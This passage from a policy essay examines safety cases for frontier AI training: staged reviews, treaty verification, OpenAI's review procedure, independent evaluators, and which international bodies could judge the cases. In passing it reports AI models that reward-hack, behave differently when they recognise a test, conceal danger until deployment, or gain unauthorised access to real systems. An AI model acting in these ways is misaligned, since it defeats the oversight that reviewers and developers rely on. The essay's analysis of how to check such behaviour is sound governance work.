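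A missing claim is the hardest fault to find. This state's case ends in week twelve, so it doesn't cover a model that behaves well throughout training but causes a disaster when a factory begins to use it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers examine every safety case alongside a "risk case," in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. They also want auditors to keep checking the safety case after approval and to withdraw approval if it no longer holds.

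### When there is no model to test

Before a training run begins, the developer has no finished model to examine, which weakens some of the four kinds of argument more than others.

Control arguments are the easiest to make before training, because the building, the network and the monitoring software already exist. OpenAI, for example, has its strongest models continually test the containment around its frontier training. These tests are better evidence than a network diagram, but they are run by current models, and the containment has to hold the next model.

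Requiring justification before training weakens inability arguments most, because developers cannot yet test the model and must instead forecast its abilities from smaller runs. These forecasts do not reliably predict a model's actual abilities. A developer could still make a convincing inability argument for a small run that used familiar methods, because earlier models of that size would show roughly what to expect. It could not make one for a run intended to exceed every earlier model.

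To assess an argument that a model is trustworthy, reviewers could check the training data and the programs that score the model's attempts for tasks that reward cheating. This would show what the training encourages, but not what the model would learn from it. AI advisers could review far more of this material than people can, but relying on their judgement would require a separate safety case for the advisers.

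In a safety case written before training, the developer therefore can't honestly claim much about the finished model, but it can argue that it will notice trouble in time to stop. To make this possible, the state would divide the run into stages and seek approval for one at a time. At the end of each stage, the developer would save a checkpoint, test it and revise the case before continuing.

In a twelve-week training run, reviews every two weeks would be safer than reviews each time the computation doubles, the interval developers often use to forecast a model's progress. At constant speed, reviews at doublings could fall after one and a half, three and six weeks, leaving the second half of the run unchecked. If each of the five two-weekly reviews stopped the chips for three days, the run would take 15 days longer, or about 18 percent. Developers would object to the delay and might ask to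 keep training while they waited for results, which would reduce the protection the reviews provide.

The developer should also set the conditions for stopping before training starts, because a team that has spent ten weeks and a large budget will be tempted to find a result acceptable. Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks a dangerous level of ability, scores rise by at most 5 points a week, and the developer tests the model every two weeks and gets each result a week later. By the time a new result arrives, the model could have trained for three weeks since the last checkpoint with a known score, and gained 15 points. The run therefore has to stop if a result reaches 45. If ability can jump suddenly, even that margin may be too small, and the safety case has to rely on containment.

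Other conditions for stopping could include a model reaching the internet, an alarm that nobody answers or the discovery that an assumption in the case was wrong. This approach partly answers critics who say that a duty to justify would amount to a ban. The state has to show that the next two weeks of training are acceptably safe and that it can stop at the end of them, but it need not prove at the start that a model it has not yet trained will be safe. In return, it accepts that reviewers may refuse to approve the fifth stage after it has paid for the first four.

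### An international body that approves the case

Scher and Thiergart sketch an agreement under which all frontier development would have to follow an approved safety case. The developer would submit a plan for training, testing and controlling its system. The plan would specify the model's design, training data, tests during training, output filters and permitted uses. An international body would approve or reject the case, and verifiers would then check that the developer followed it.

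Approval would apply to a particular use. A company whose safety case covered using a model in its own AI research could not sell the model to the public or have it run a drug business. The forbidden uses might be very profitable, which is one reason to expect cheating. Another is that a developer might find the promised monitoring too expensive, or be unable to make the promised safeguards work.

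Verifiers would have to answer several questions, and Scher and Thiergart suggest a method for each:

- **Did the training match the plan?** They could re-run parts of it, as in compute accounting.
- **Were the tests genuine?** They could repeat them, or use a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved.
- **Did the experiments described in the case take place?** They could repeat some, or require a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
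- **Are the controls working?** They could keep the model's parameters in a few secure places and check the controls there.
- **Is anyone developing frontier AI without a case?** They could use chip accounts if frontier training still needs a great deal of computation.

If frontier training needed much less computation than it does now, the last question would be very hard to answer. Verifiers would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services, and perhaps on tracking people with the relevant skills, which would raise objections about privacy and sovereignty.

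Scher and Thiergart caution that these tools are generally immature. Existing chips may not be secure enough against a state adversary for re-running or protected tests. An agreement needed soon would therefore depend on much more direct access, such as letting inspectors read the code. They still think the approach would probably verify that developers followed their safety cases if engineers built the right technology.

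Scher and Thiergart's other caveat is that following a safety case makes a system safe only if the case is good. This caveat is more serious, because better technology would not remove it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the body has approved a sound case, and a 90 percent chance that the developer follows it. The chance of both is 72 percent, and perfect verification would raise it only to 80 percent. For now, most research on verification concerns whether the developer follows the case. Scher and Thiergart devote most of their report to limits on training compute, because they consider AI safety too poorly understood to properly discuss agreements based on safety cases.

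### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

Two years after that sketch, a leading developer began to apply the idea to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026 and published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

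*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, a safety case should cover three technical subjects: training, containment and live monitoring. During training, the developer should find and repair tasks that reward cheating, and watch for models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. The developer should keep tamper-proof records of what its models do so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.

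The procedure for reviewing a case resembles the one that Clymer and colleagues recommended:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the case.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The first team must reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist and the head or a vice-president of research, and each of them can veto the run.
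4. If a priority alarm goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If somebody finds a problem that may undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts its plan for pausing every run affected.

On paper, this puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to train, because a single unconvinced reviewer can stop the run. A reviewer's failure to respond also counts against training, which is the reverse of the 30-day rule in the early MIRI draft.

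In November, OpenAI described a wider system that includes safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that models are trained without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet. It also says that OpenAI can stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could test this figure on the spot, so it would suit a treaty better than a general promise to act quickly.

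These measures show that a developer can run a justification procedure before and during frontier training without giving up frontier training. They are weaker evidence about whether the procedure would stop a run the company badly wanted, since everyone with a veto works for the company. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, says that OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. They are concerned that the company's communications about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter is their own account, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. If they are right that colleagues are afraid, the company may find it harder to get a frank dissent report.

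### Can anyone write a good case yet?

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it cannot. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects that companies would continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval.

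Westover also objects that a check before deployment comes too late, because someone could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making one, even if the company never releases it. He adds that a promise to stop later is hard to believe, whereas slowing down now shows that a company is serious.

Requiring the safety case before training, and counting theft of the model as an unacceptable outcome, would answer much of the objection about timing. It would strengthen the objection about evidence, because reviewers would know less about the model. Reviewing the case in stages would help with the lack of evidence only while the developer can still contain what it has trained so far.

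Long reaches a similar conclusion from the engineering side, arguing that anyone who applies the usual methods of safety engineering to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. Supporters of safety cases also acknowledge unsolved problems. *Safety Cases*, an AISI paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but lists open research questions about how to write and use them.

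For now, Westover prefers simple restrictions, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research or a cap on the computing power spent on it. He would then seek an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. He still wants governments to assess risks when they decide how fast to proceed, so he would let safety cases inform that decision but not determine it.

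Westover's argument is strongest for the most capable models. It is much weaker for models clearly too limited to cause a catastrophe, where an inability argument may be enough. An agreement could set a fixed limit for the most capable models and use safety cases for the limited ones. Models near the line would be difficult, because reviewers might disagree about whether the inability argument still works for them. Westover also mentions, as a lesser concern, that auditors might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. That danger would be greater if the reviewers came from rival states.

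### Safe training for a hostile purpose

Even a perfect safety case would not settle whether a model's purpose is acceptable. Suppose a state trains a model to shut down another country's power grid. The safety case could correctly show that the data centre is sealed, the model obeys its operators, and nobody can steal a copy. The model would still be a weapon, and its obedience would make it more effective.

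Part of the explanation is that safety engineers usually ask whether a system will cause harm when people use it as intended. Long notes that they normally give less attention to adversarial use. A weapon, however, causes harm when used as intended. A safety case can also cover misuse, and Clymer and colleagues include catastrophes caused by people who misuse a model. But the developer also has to justify its assumptions about users, for example that companies with access to a model will keep to the terms of service. When the developer is a government, the matching assumption is that it will use the model only as declared. This assumption repeats the statement of purpose and is just as hard to prove.

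The four kinds of argument differ in how much they would reassure a rival. Controls that a government operates do not restrain that government. A model that reliably refused to attack other countries would be more reassuring, but its owner could train the refusal away. An inability argument would resolve the rival's concern about the model as tested, since a model that cannot help anyone attack a power grid cannot help its own government do so either.

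Developers are finding it increasingly difficult to argue that frontier models lack dangerous capabilities. Models have already gained unauthorised access to real systems, so a state could hardly claim that its next, more capable model would be unable to help with a cyberattack. The state would have to defend the purpose of the training run separately, with evidence about the training tasks and an account of its other chips.

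## Who would judge the justifications

Judging a state's justification for a training run involves three tasks, and an agreement could give each to a different body. The first is assessment, which reviewers did in the earlier example of a run for materials research when they estimated a 70 percent chance that the purpose was permitted. The second is deciding whether 70 percent is enough. The third is making the state stop if the probability is judged too low and the run continues.

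Assessing a state's justification requires engineers who understand training. Deciding whether the justification is sufficient also depends on how much risk the world should accept, and engineers have no special authority on that question. Enforcing the decision requires power over the state, such as the ability to cut off its chip imports. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Auditors could do the assessment, but states would still have to agree on who decides and who enforces.

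### Five possible judges

| Judge | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical secretariat of an international agency | Good, if it can recruit | Fair, though states choose its head | Weeks | Little of its own |
| Council of states | Low | Low, since members vote by national interest | Days, or never if it is split | Can call for sanctions |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | High in a few countries | Each institute belongs to a government | Weeks | Depends on each government |
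| Inspectorate that certifies national regulators | Enough to audit a regulator | Fair | Quick for each run, slow to spot a bad regulator | Loss of certification and trade |
| Rival states | High in the United States and China | None | Quick if both sides want it | Each can block or retaliate |

Scholefield and colleagues favour national institutes, which already have staff who test advanced models. But China was not a member when nine countries and the European Union launched a network of such institutes in November 2024. An institute may also have to judge a training run that its own government wants.

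*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or projects. Each national regulator would oversee its own companies, and the organisation would check that the regulator met agreed minimum standards. A developer's own government, not foreign inspectors, would examine its training runs and files, which would protect industrial secrets. The proposal covers only civilian AI, and Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and harder.

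Aviation, one of their models, shows both the appeal and the weakness of this approach. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators, and governments generally rely on one another's aircraft approvals. The American regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing's staff, and most other countries relied on its judgement. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. The American regulator would have passed almost any audit of its general competence, yet it had missed a fatal fault in this aircraft. An AI inspectorate could likewise miss a serious danger in a particular training run.

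Review by rivals has the opposite strengths. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve a run. The United States presumably wants any American run to go ahead, so the Chinese inspector effectively decides. She has good reason to look hard for faults, but also a reason to refuse a harmless run that would put China behind. Fear of retaliation would discourage such refusals, since China will have its own runs to submit. But the same fear could lead the two countries to approve each other's dangerous runs, putting everyone else at risk.

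### Votes in the MIRI draft

MIRI's early draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives the International Superintelligence Agency an Executive Council of 15 states and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, but each has one vote and no veto. The other ten members serve two-year terms. The Executive Council needs ten members for a quorum.

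Under *Article IV*, the agency can refuse or pause a medium-sized run. The text does not specify which part of the agency would do so, but the secretariat has the technical reviewers. A state could appeal excessive delay to the council or to the Director-General, whose staff would be causing the delay.

The draft divides the work more clearly for exceptions to the usual limits, which it calls carveouts. The Director-General must consider the activity safe, and two-thirds of the council must vote for it. The draft does not specify whether that means two-thirds of all 15 members or of those present. If it means all members, a carveout needs ten votes, so six members can block one. If it means those present, seven votes would be enough when only ten members attend. Six opponents could still block the carveout by staying away, because the remaining nine would not make a quorum.

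Suppose the United States asks for a carveout to train a medical model. All 15 members attend. Seven vote in favour, five vote against and three, unable to follow the technical argument, abstain. The result depends on the voting rule:

| Rule | Votes required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all members must approve | 10 in favour | Refused |
| Two-thirds of those voting must approve | 8 of 12 in favour | Refused |
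| A majority of those voting must approve | 7 of 12 in favour | Approved |
| The run may start unless a majority of all members objects | 8 against to stop it | Approved |
| The run may start unless three-quarters of all members object | 12 against to stop it | Approved |

A voting rule in effect sets a burden of proof. If ten of the 15 members must approve a training run, a member who is too confused to vote either way has the same effect as one who votes against it. If the run starts unless eight members object, that member's abstention helps the state that wants to train.

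Under the draft, a medium-sized run may proceed if the agency says nothing, which helps the state when the agency is divided. A state that wants a carveout, however, has to assemble a coalition. This difference makes sense if carveouts are more dangerous than medium-sized runs.

The Director-General would have powers that might worry a large state. If delay would be a security risk, she could change the FLOP thresholds at once, and the change would last 30 days without a vote, which is more than a third of a twelve-week run. Keeping it longer would require a majority of the members present and voting, which could be as few as six states at a bare quorum. But she would also depend on governments for her job, because the council would appoint her for four years by a two-thirds majority, could recall her by the same majority, and could renew her term once. A Director-General who hoped for a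 second term would hesitate to refuse a run that six members of the council wanted.

Enforcement is more dispersed. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on chips. But any party may take Protective Actions itself if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The draft requires that party to try milder measures first, except in emergencies. A rival might therefore act on its own reading of the evidence and enforce a refusal before the council had voted.

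### Technical findings and political decisions

The nuclear and chemical weapons bodies separate the job of assessing compliance from the job of ruling on it. IAEA inspectors report to their Director General, and a board of 35 states decides whether a country has broken its obligations. The board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which alone can impose binding sanctions. The OPCW similarly divides the work between its technical staff and its member states.

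In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria said it was a military site with no nuclear function, cleared the ruins, and allowed IAEA inspectors to visit once, in June 2008. In May 2011, the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month, the IAEA's board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council took no action.

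The technical staff reached a clear conclusion without claiming certainty. Fewer than half the board's members voted to accept it, which was enough because abstentions did not count. If the rules had required two-thirds of all members, or 24 votes, the finding would have failed on the same evidence.

The chemical weapons case is messier because the technical staff disagreed. After the attack on Douma in April 2018, an OPCW fact-finding mission had to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no authority to say who. In March 2019 it found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had, and that the chemical was probably chlorine. According to an internal engineering assessment that leaked two months later, the two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Russia and Syria presented the leak as proof that the OPCW had suppressed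 inconvenient evidence. The OPCW stood by its report, and in January 2023 a separate team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

That team existed only because the member states had voted, by 82 to 24 and over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW assign blame. So a political decision determined which questions the experts could answer. An AI agreement should settle in advance whether its reviewers may judge a run's purpose or only report the data and the compute. It should also have them publish dissents, so that disagreement looks like an ordinary part of science and not like a cover-up, as it does when it leaks. OpenAI's dissent reports, which one team writes about another team's safety case, would be a reasonable model.

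In both cases, delay and deadlock helped the accused, because Syria lost nothing while others argued. If training runs needed prior approval, delay and deadlock would help the accuser instead, because a run could not start until it was approved. A state could then stop a competitor just by prolonging the argument.

### How much weight should a state's own account get?

Reviewers could accept whatever a government certifies or redo its entire analysis. In 2014, the International Court of Justice took a position between these two in a whaling case that depended on a purpose test much like the one proposed for AI.

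The international whaling convention allows a government to license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan relied on this exception for a programme in the Antarctic and argued that the state issuing the permits should judge their purpose. Australia, which brought the case, said that the research was a cover for commercial whaling. The court held that the licensing state's opinion alone could not settle a programme's purpose. It asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims, and expected Japan to explain this. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year but could not adequately justify that number, had published little from the research, and had made no changes when its catch fell far below the target. The court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4.

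Under the same standard, reviewers of a training run would ask whether the data, the tasks and the number of operations are reasonable for the declared purpose. They would not need to agree that the project was worthwhile or that its designers had chosen the best method. It is encouraging that generalist judges were able to apply this standard to whaling with the help of expert witnesses. But the case took nearly four years, and Japan started a new Antarctic programme in 2015 and left the whaling commission in 2019.

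A government's certificate is weak evidence if the government would issue it whether or not the training run had a forbidden purpose. Suppose that 10 percent of declared runs have a forbidden purpose, and that a national regulator approves every honest run and, under pressure from its ministers, 80 percent of the forbidden ones. An approved run would still have about an 8 percent chance of having a forbidden purpose. An independent reviewer who approved 90 percent of honest runs and 20 percent of forbidden ones would reduce that chance to 2.4 percent, but would wrongly refuse a tenth of the honest runs. An agreement could therefore reasonably defer more to a national regulator that has refused runs its own government wanted, and in cases where a mistake would do limited harm.

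### A shortage of independent experts

Few people can tell a good justification from a bad one. A footnote to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence laboratory, that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. Reviewing a run takes less skill than leading one, so more people could do it, but most of them work, have worked, or would like to work for the companies they would be reviewing.

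Reviewers are likely to be captured, meaning that they come to share the interests of those they review. A secretariat could ban its staff from joining a developer for some years after they leave, but it would then have to pay them enough to make up for the restriction. Governments present a similar problem. An international agency usually recruits from many countries, and some employees will have to return to a ministry where officials remember how they voted or what they wrote.

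### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest existing practice is at two American companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had much the same access as the company's own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine the material and report their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it for money.

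Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

Those redactions were large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

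METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, then updated the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

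This is good evidence that outsiders can read a developer's secret files, disagree with part of its case and say so. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not truly independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. His article appeared before METR's November reviews, in which METR was more willing to criticise than he seemed to expect. The reviews do not resolve his objection about authority, because METR cannot stop a training run.

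OpenAI allows its assessors less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR's task is the closest to judging a justification. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed access.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for faults such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that the company uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no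 payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI turned down.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of this arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

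Mowshowitz is glad that the pilots exist but thinks they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. He also thinks that Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, is doing something close to contract work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo was saying OpenAI's limits on access might prevent it from reaching a definite finding. Under an affirmative duty to justify training, the lack of a finding would count against the developer, whereas under these agreements OpenAI can carry on training.

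Review between states would lack several things that make these arrangements work. The companies choose their assessors and do not have to fear that METR will build a competing model. Everyone involved can also go to the same courts. Four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An international secretariat would need that kind of trust from both Washington and Beijing, and four American companies' trust in an American nonprofit is little evidence that a secretariat could get it.

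Redaction would also be a bigger problem for an international council. A reader of METR's October assessment has to trust METR about evidence that Anthropic removed. If China controlled the redactions for a Chinese training run, the council voting on it would likewise have to trust someone else about evidence it couldn't see. The council could let the secretariat control the redactions instead, but then China would have to trust foreign officials with its secrets.

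### Why a leading state might refuse any judge

In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work, under which no country could use a Security Council veto to protect itself after breaking the rules. The Soviet Union expected the American side to outvote it and refused. A leading AI power could refuse for the same reason today. In the MIRI draft's council, the United States and China would each have one vote in 15, and neither could block a decision alone. States with no frontier industry would lose little by rejecting an American training run and might welcome the delay. Their caution could also be sincere, since they would share the danger of a catastrophe but receive few of the profits.

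Trager and colleagues propose trade as the main incentive. Participating states would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. To keep its own certificate, a state might have to write these bans into its law. Enforcement would then be the default, and states that wanted to exempt a violator would have to organise to do so. Poorer countries could have the organisation monitor their companies for them, and would get help obtaining safe AI technology. The board would include states with and without frontier industries, along with technical experts and civil society.

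The MIRI draft relies on similar pressure. The agency would normally allow sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to non-parties.

Such inducements work best on countries that need foreign chips and customers, and are weakest for the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The United States designs most of the world's advanced AI chips and has an enormous home market, and China is building its own supply. If a government values a training run at 30 units and would lose 20 units by losing its certificate, it will train without permission. A smaller country that values the run equally but would lose 40 units will comply.

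For the United States and China, the incentive to accept a judge would have to be the chance to restrain each other. Either might give a judge the power to stop its own training runs if it believed the judge would be willing to stop its rival's too. Review by the two rivals would be biased, but they would find it more attractive than a council because neither would have to give other countries a vote. Those countries would then have no say over a danger they share.
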